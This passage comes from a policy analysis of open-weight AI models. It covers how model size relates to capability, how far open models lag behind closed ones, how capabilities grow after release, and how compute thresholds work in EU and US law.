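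These tests matter for people who use a model as its developer published it, but less for a determined attacker, who can remove the refusals from a model of either size. A larger model may therefore be safer for the public and still more dangerous if an attacker retrains it.

### Safeguards for each size

Some developers already apply weaker safeguards to their smaller models. In autumn 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under its AI Safety Level 3, which required stronger protection against theft of the weights and misuse for weapons. Two weeks later it released Claude Haiku 4.5, its smaller, cheaper model, under Level 2. Anthropic based the decision on tests of what Haiku could do, and it has never published a parameter count for either model.

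Meta made a similar distinction in 2026 when it rated the small Muse Glimmer lower for chemical and biological risk than the larger Muse Spark. In both cases the smaller model received a lower rating because it did worse on the relevant tests. A later small model that did better on them would need the higher safeguards.

Reflection's ratings instead depend on a comparison with other open models. It rated Beam's biological risk as "limited", which means under its rules that the model doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or expand the threats beyond those from comparable open models. Beam could therefore score twice as high as the expert reference on dangerous pathogens, rank first among 13 models, and still receive the lowest level of concern in its developer's assessment. Beam might have received a worse rating if other open models had been far weaker.

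This is a reasonable way to judge the marginal risk of one release, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should consider absolute risk too, since small increases add up.

### Size and ability across families

Differences between developers can outweigh very large differences in model size. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models, listed these scores on its general index of ability.

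| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 50 billion | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | 26 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 |
| Beam | 501 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
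| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 120 billion | 12 billion | 14 |

The largest model also scores highest, but size has little to do with how the others rank. Mistral Large 4 has twice the total parameters of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and more than three times the active parameters, but scores seven points lower. Qwen3.8-27B scores two points higher than Beam, which has nearly 19 times as many total parameters.

Across all 12 models on the list, the rank correlation with score is about 0.7 for total parameters but only about 0.5 for active parameters. A value of 1 would mean that the models came in the same order by size and by score, and 0 would mean no relationship. These are rough figures from a small group of strong models, and size would probably matter more in a group that also included many weak ones. Even so, a rule based on either count would misjudge some of these models badly.

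How far a small model appears to trail larger ones also depends on the test. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) reports that, on the version of the index used in August, Qwen3.8-27B scored one point below both GLM-5.2 and the 1.7-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro. Qwen3.8-Max, which has 89 times as many total parameters as Qwen3.8-27B, scored 58 at its launch that month. GLM-5.3 scored 60 in August, eight points above Qwen3.8-27B, and its lead was 12 points on the November version.

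Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, but the small model scored 87% as high as GLM-5.3 in August and only 63% as high in November. Small models may keep up on tests that the leading models already do well on but fall behind on harder ones. This matters for dangerous capabilities because an attack may depend on its hardest step.

Several things that parameter counts leave out explain why the order is so irregular:

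- **Experts:** Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, so it does more arithmetic per token than Beam, with its 23 billion active parameters. Total parameters are probably a better guide to how many facts a model can store, and active ones to how much work it does at each step.
- **Data:** *ViroBench* (2026) compared 66 models that read genetic sequences and found that training on a greater diversity of viruses mattered more than having more parameters. A small model that the researchers built on this finding outperformed much larger ones by 67.5%. More data on a subject doesn't always help, though. OpenAI roughly halved the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.
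- **Later training:** Refinement after the initial training can change a model's abilities without changing its parameter count at all.
- **Reasoning time:** In April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 39 at low effort and 42 at medium effort. Google's Gemma 4 31B matched the lower score and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B the higher one.
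- **Tools:** Besides a browser, software for managing a long task can help a small model recover from mistakes.

The Artificial Analysis index combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and knowledge, but none of them measures help with weapons, which matters most for a decision about safety. Beam scored lower than Qwen3.8-27B on that index in November but had the highest score of any model in Reflection's test of dangerous pathogens. A developer that used general ability or parameter count to choose which weights to withhold could publish a more dangerous model than the one it withheld.

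## How long does a size limit keep a capability out of open models?

Developers keep getting more ability out of the same number of parameters, so a size limit that holds back today's strongest models will let equally strong ones through later. On common benchmarks, a model about a thirtieth of the size may catch up in roughly a year and a half. But the number of parameters needed to store obscure facts hardly falls. A limit that only one developer observes usually fails sooner, because another developer publishes a large model as good as the one withheld.

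### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how fast models improve for their size. They define a model's capability density as

ρ = N_eff / N

where N is the model's number of parameters and N_eff, its effective size, is the number a reference model would need to get the same score. A model with 4 billion parameters that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

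To find the effective size, the researchers trained reference models in six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters. They used these models to fit a curve that predicts a model's loss on the answers to test questions from its size and amount of training data. They then used other, stronger models to fit a second curve that predicts test score from loss. Working backwards through the two curves converts any test score into the size of the reference model that would reach it when trained on one trillion tokens.

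They applied this to 29 open base models, using five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend they call the densing law. Meta's first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By the second half of 2024, two small models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, had reached about 3.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise largely to more and better training data. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, which it cleaned more carefully. Better algorithms and architectures also help. But of the models the team checked that were made by pruning or distilling a larger one, only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density than the model it came from. Distillation can still be useful, because a student with a lower density than its teacher can be better than a model of the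 same size trained without a teacher.

The trend has several weak points:

- It covers less than two years, and the rate depends on the tests. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, density had doubled only about every 144 days before the release of ChatGPT.
- The effective size of a large model is an extrapolation from reference models with under a billion parameters.
- Newer models may have seen the test questions in training, which would raise their scores without making them more capable. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it for later work.
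- Some of the team work at ModelBest, the company behind the MiniCPM models, which are among the densest in the study.

### From a trillion parameters to 30 billion

If the number of parameters needed for a fixed score halves every H months, the time until it fits under a limit is

t = H × log₂(N₀ / N)

where N₀ is the size of the first model to reach the score and N is the limit. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites a later estimate of the densing law with a doubling time of 3.5 months. Going from one trillion parameters to 30 billion takes about five halvings, since 1,000 / 2⁵ ≈ 31. At 3.5 months each, that is about 18 months.

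| Size limit | Halving every 3.5 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 6 months | 10 months | 21 months |
| 100 billion | 12 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 30 billion | 18 months | 30 months | 61 months |
| 8 billion | 24 months | 42 months | 84 months |

The halving rate matters much more than the exact limit. Cutting the limit from 30 billion to 15 billion parameters would make open models far less useful but would delay the capability by only one more halving, or 3.5 months at the fastest rate. If the halvings came once a year, the original limit would keep the capability out for five years.

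The fastest rate can't continue indefinitely. After about six years, a result that once took a trillion parameters would take only a million, which is hard to believe. Nobody knows when the rate will slow, so a policy that relies on the five-year figure is risky.

The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score and allows a rough check on more recent models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, scored 144.9 in February 2026. That matched the score of the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba had launched five months earlier and kept closed. The parameter count needed for that score therefore halved nearly five times in five months, three times as fast as under the densing law.

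But Qwen3-Max was a weak starting point. In July 2025 Alibaba had already published a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 145.8. The 35-billion-parameter model came seven months later and is about one-seventh the size, which works out to one halving every 2.6 months. This is still slightly faster than the densing law predicts, but Epoch's uncertainty range for the small model runs from 141 to 151, and two models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

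### Facts shrink less than skills

Small models lose more factual knowledge than mathematical skill, and Li estimates how much storage facts need. For example, a model that can narrow an institution's founding date to a period of about 500 years still needs roughly nine bits to record the exact year (2⁹ = 512). Earlier experiments suggest that a model can store about two to four bits of facts per parameter, so better training can't fit unlimited knowledge into a small model.

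Li tested this with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, covering facts such as founding years, or a computer scientist's field and one example of their work. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size explained about 91% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted knowledge better than active parameters did.

Li then compared 100 open models released at different times, controlling for size. If factual knowledge followed the densing law, scores should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. They rose by 0.13 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. At the measured rate, scores would rise about two points over 18 months, compared with the 23 predicted by the densing law.

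This is good evidence that benchmark scores exaggerate how completely a small new model replaces a large old one. The relationship with size may look a little neater than it is, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. Models can also refuse questions they could have answered correctly. Neither problem is likely to explain a tenfold difference from the prediction.

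A size limit should therefore keep memorised specialist detail out of open models for longer than it keeps out skill at programming or mathematics, though an attacker can look up some of the missing detail.

Skill at long tasks may also be harder to fit into a small model than skill at short ones, but the evidence for this is weaker. All five tests behind the densing law consist of short problems, so they don't show whether the law holds for work that takes a model hours. Models also can't always make full use of the long texts they accept. Mozilla reports that Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% at finding several items in a million-token text, compared with 41% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the largest open models. If a model of that size struggles with this, one with 30 billion parameters probably will too for some time.

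### How far behind are open models?

The densing law describes how quickly the model size needed for a given result shrinks. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open model of any size matching it. The lag matters more to a developer deciding alone, because a competitor's large open model makes the developer's own size limit nearly useless.

Epoch found that from January to May 2026, the best open model lagged the best model of any kind by an average of four months. For each day, it found the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better than that day's best open model. This test is generous to open models, since one could count as having caught up when it was still probably somewhat worse. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points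 on Epoch's index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares an open model with the first public closed model that scored at least as high on another index, from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out.

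The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures only cyber skills. It puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch's own cyber index.

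| Ability measured | Open models | Date (2026) | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (Epoch's index) | Best available each day | January–May | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| General (Artificial Analysis index) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December | 93 days |
| General (Artificial Analysis index) | Amazon Ergo | 3 December | 177 days |
| Cyber (AISI) | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | July | 4–7 months |
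| Cyber (Epoch) | GLM-5.3 | October | 6–7 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | Open models in METR's tests | September | 4.4 months |

These numbers can't be averaged, because the tests, the models and the definitions of catching up all differ. For instance, Signal and Syntax reports that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind on tests in several fields. That figure is outside AISI's range, which covers only cyber.

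The general figures are probably too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though poor hosting of the open models may account for some of that. Closed developers also don't release some of their strongest models, so they may have reached a given score long before the public record shows.

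Most of the open models in the table are far too large for a home computer, but Epoch's scores give a rough idea of the lag for one that would fit. A 35-billion-parameter model compressed as tightly as Google compresses Gemma 4 would take up about 22 gigabytes and fit on a high-end gaming graphics card. In April 2025, OpenAI's closed o3 already scored higher than Qwen3.5 Flash, a model of that size, would in February 2026. The lag was therefore at least ten months, and slightly more if compression reduced the model's ability.

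Compared with the six months that Epoch found for the best open models under its stricter rule, this suggests that a limit of about 35 billion parameters would add only about four months to the delay in general capabilities, and only if every leading developer complied.

### Gains after release

After a developer tests and releases a model, users can extend its abilities by letting it reason for longer, connecting it to tools or training it further. Any of these can make a dangerous ability available earlier than the release tests suggested.

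A bigger computing budget can make a model more capable without changing its weights. In a study of hacking tasks summarised on the web page *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded on half of the tasks that take human experts about 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. The task length that models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the increase equalled about ten months of progress (log₂(10.5/3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10). That is longer than the 5.7 months by which the open GLM-5 trailed the closed models. Part of the gain may come from giving the model a second chance, since the researchers reran only its failures.

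Tools can also improve an open model's performance, as a web browser did in OpenAI's worst-case biology tests of gpt-oss, and better tools keep appearing after the weights are released.

Further training can also raise a model's ability, as Moonshot has shown with a model anyone could download. It published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and launched Kimi K3.1 Pro three months later. According to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, K3.1 Pro is an upgraded K3 that received much more computing power in post-training. It scored 61.2% on Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, up from K3's 55.95%. Few outsiders could afford such training for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but a wealthy company or a government could have started from the same public weights.

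A developer that tests a model once, with a small budget and no tools, can therefore conclude that it falls below a danger threshold and be wrong within months. The developer can reduce this risk by testing with large budgets, good tools and malicious fine-tuning, and by leaving a margin below the threshold for improvements it can't foresee. The margin has to be larger for open weights because the developer can't withdraw them after release.

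### Twelve days of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Withholding a model delays open access to its capabilities, and the length of the delay varies greatly. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights 12 days later, on 4 November, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports.

By Raschka's measure, Moonshot released the weights 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same general score. Moonshot took 52 of those days to catch up and launch the model, then held back the weights for the other 12, less than a fifth of the lag.

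Twelve days is long enough for some useful testing. After Moonshot launched the earlier Kimi K3 on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested its hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the open release as still to come. If such a test found a serious danger, the developer could at least postpone releasing the weights. Outsiders could likewise test K3.1 Pro through the API during the closed period, but they couldn't fine-tune the weights to see what an attacker might do with them.

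Moonshot's main safety measure was to remove cyber-related data from the model's training material and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping its general programming skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company as aiming not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures.

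The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still did better than Kimi K3. So the release probably raised the hacking ability of open models, even if it stayed behind the best closed ones, as Moonshot claims. Nobody outside Moonshot had verified the scores when it announced them. Someone with enough computing power could also train the missing skills back in, and the strong programming ability that Moonshot kept in the model would make this easier.

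The delay was far too short for defenders to repair much software. Suppose, for illustration, that hospitals need nine months to replace a vulnerable program after a closed model first becomes able to exploit it. If an equally capable open model arrives after six months, attackers have three months to use it against the hospitals. Delaying that model by another 12 days would barely shorten this period. A limit that every developer observed and that held for 18 months would give the hospitals time to finish, provided they started at once and knew what to fix.

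Defenders usually need access to the withheld model, or one like it, to know what to fix. A developer can give software maintainers and hospitals early access so they can find and repair flaws during the months of delay. If it sells access to everyone on the same day, defenders and attackers start at the same time, though the developer can still watch for misuse. In biology, the delay would mainly give governments time to put DNA screening in place.

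The shrinking cyber lag found by AISI makes early access more urgent. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports the institute's warning that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. Moonshot gave them a firm date for K3.1 Pro and kept to it, which helps with planning. But it announced the date at launch, before outsiders had tested the model, and did not say what findings would have made it wait longer.

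## Do laws draw the line at model size?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States, those of the European Union, California and New York, set thresholds by training compute rather than parameter count. Compute is roughly six times the active parameters times the training tokens, so a compute threshold still tends to separate the larger models in a family from the smaller ones. If a developer trains every model on 30 trillion tokens, those with more than about 56 billion active parameters exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and those with more than about 560 billion exceed the 10²⁶ FLOP that both states use. Developers can still publish the weights of models above these thresholds, but they take on extra duties.

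### The EU's threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

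A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. Its safeguards don't count as grounds, because the Commission classifies a model before considering them, as Meta does in its own framework. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold if it considers the model equally capable or influential.

Providers of open-source models below the threshold don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't need a representative there. They all still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemptions are based on the view that open models help research and that publishing the weights, the architecture and instructions for use already provides much of the transparency the law requires. They end once a model counts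 as a systemic risk, because publishing a model doesn't make it less dangerous.

The exemption also depends on the licence. The Commission rules out licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users, or a separate commercial licence for particular uses, but it accepts proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. Muse Spark Open, the open Qwen3.8-Max and Mistral Large 4 all restrict some commercial uses, so they probably wouldn't qualify even if they were below the compute threshold. Models under Apache 2.0, such as Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, probably would. So the smaller models in these families are more likely to be exempt because of their licences as well as their compute.

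Above the threshold, the provider has the same formal duties whether it sells access through an API or publishes the weights. But it must keep reducing the risks for as long as the model is in use, and a recall ordered by the Commission would not reach copies people had already downloaded.

These duties usually don't apply to someone who modifies a published model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than it takes to remove the model's refusals.

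### Where the Llama 4 models fall

Meta's token counts put Behemoth above the EU's threshold and the two published Llama 4 models below it.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Published |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | No | Published |
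| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | No | Published |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 288 billion | Over 30 trillion | At least 5.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Never published |

Behemoth's token count is the least certain because Meta announced the model before training had finished. The uncertainty hardly matters for the EU's threshold, because Behemoth would have crossed it after 5.8 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the reported number. Scout would have needed 98 trillion tokens to cross it.

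The choice between active and total parameters matters much more. The Commission's guidelines use total parameters in the formula only for dense models. For other designs, they count the operations that training actually performs, which means using active parameters. Applying the dense-model formula to Maverick's 400 billion total parameters would give 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put the model above the threshold. It would do the same to Scout.

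The evidence suggests that the EU's threshold was not the reason Meta withheld Behemoth. In July 2024, after the EU had adopted the Act, Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, which is also above the threshold. Withholding Behemoth's weights would not have exempted Meta from the Act's duties if it had sold access to the model in Europe. The newspaper reports about Behemoth concern its performance, and none of them mentions the threshold.

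None of the four models is likely to have crossed 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold for a frontier model under SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI. Behemoth, Meta's largest Llama, would have needed 58 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, so it probably would not have qualified either.

### How the rules count distillation

Maverick learned partly from Behemoth, so its own training run doesn't include all the computation behind it. The Commission leaves the computation used to train a teacher out of the student's total, but it counts the computation used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, including data the developer throws away. If a teacher generates 100 answers and the developer keeps the best ten, the student's total includes the computation for all 100.

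The guidelines don't specifically mention the probabilities that a teacher produces for a student, but providers should generally count all computation that contributes to a model's abilities. Running a finished teacher to produce these probabilities therefore probably counts. Running Behemoth over all 22 trillion of Maverick's tokens would have taken about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to put Maverick above the threshold.

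Meta instead collected most of the probabilities while Behemoth was training, and that computation arguably belongs to the teacher's training, which doesn't count toward Maverick's total. If Meta had to run Behemoth separately over just under half of the tokens, the most that Meta's description allows, Maverick's total would be about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below the threshold, but by less than the 30% error that the Commission allows in such estimates. Two nearly identical students could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because of when the developer recorded the teacher's outputs.

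When a student starts with some of the teacher's weights, the compute used to train those weights does count toward the student's total. This would apply to Mistral's Ministral models, which Mistral made by pruning a larger model.

Lawyers have also read the guidelines more strictly. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) suggests that a distilled model inherits the compute of the original. Two parts of the guidelines support this reading. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, and it mentions distillation when discussing how hard models are to tell apart. But the annex has a more specific rule that explicitly excludes the teacher's training compute, so a student with its own pre-training run, such as Maverick or Muse Glimmer, probably counts on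 its own. The guidelines aren't binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). That version defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could have argued that a model much weaker than the larger one fell outside this definition.

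New York legislators then dropped the RAISE Act's provision on distilled models. The final text follows California's definition of a frontier model and has no separate rule for distilled models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A small open model distilled from a frontier model will therefore be covered only if its own training compute exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. That is very unlikely, because a model with 30 billion active parameters would need more than 550 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold.

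### Is compute a good place to draw the line?

The best argument for a compute threshold is that regulators can apply it before a model is trained. Developers have to plan their computing before a large training run, and the Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance. Nobody can test a model for dangerous capabilities until it exists. Compute also depends on both the model's size and the amount of training data, whereas a parameter limit would account only for size.

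In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler similarly defended compute as the best available first filter for finding models that need closer scrutiny, but argued that regulators shouldn't use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. The EU's law partly follows this approach, since providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can add models that the threshold misses.

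The machine learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work well. Later developments support her argument. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count the extra computing a model does before it answers, and Bengio and colleagues credit that extra computing with especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

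A compute threshold can also miss a model like Muse Glimmer, which outscored human experts on questions about dangerous pathogens but whose training probably used less than a third of the compute set by the EU's threshold. That threshold would catch Llama 3.1 405B, which gave would-be attackers no significant help in Meta's tests. The tests were very different, so Glimmer isn't necessarily the more dangerous model, but the contrast makes it hard to defend compute as more than a first filter.

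A fixed threshold also covers more models as training runs grow. Alibaba's open Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters and would cross the EU's threshold after training on about 18 trillion tokens, half as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. It is probably above the threshold, but Alibaba has not disclosed the token count that would confirm this.

The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability. It can change the threshold and add benchmarks, and it has said it will keep looking for other criteria. New York and California also consider the developer's size, applying their strictest duties to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This spares start-ups, but a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's.

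The US federal government has chosen capability tests. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a voluntary government review of models before release (Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026)). The benchmarks will help determine which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Such tests measure danger more directly than training compute does, but their results come later than a compute figure, and outsiders can't check classified tests.

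### US federal policy on open weights

The federal government supports open-weight models and has not restricted their release. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that the government encourage open models but left developers to decide whether to publish their weights. The June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" of AI.

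White House officials told AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August 2026 that the review set up by the order does not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) adds that the exclusion applies "at least for now". These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the public can't check them against the framework, which the White House had no plans to publish (Hess, 2026, in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

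In the EU, open models lose their exemption when they become powerful enough. The US government reportedly takes almost the reverse approach, asking to review powerful models only if they are closed. A company that withholds its largest model could therefore face more federal scrutiny than one that publishes an equally capable model, though the practical difference is small as long as the review is voluntary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory reviews of powerful models, both open and closed.

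The White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security did not include open-weight AI, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. But on 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support" for such models (The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*).

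Chinese models are the main exception to this support. In November the administration was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials had not yet restricted the models themselves. Two Republican House committee chairs wanted to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models (HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*). Both proposals depend on a model's country of origin, so they would apply to Alibaba's smallest open Qwen model as well as its largest.
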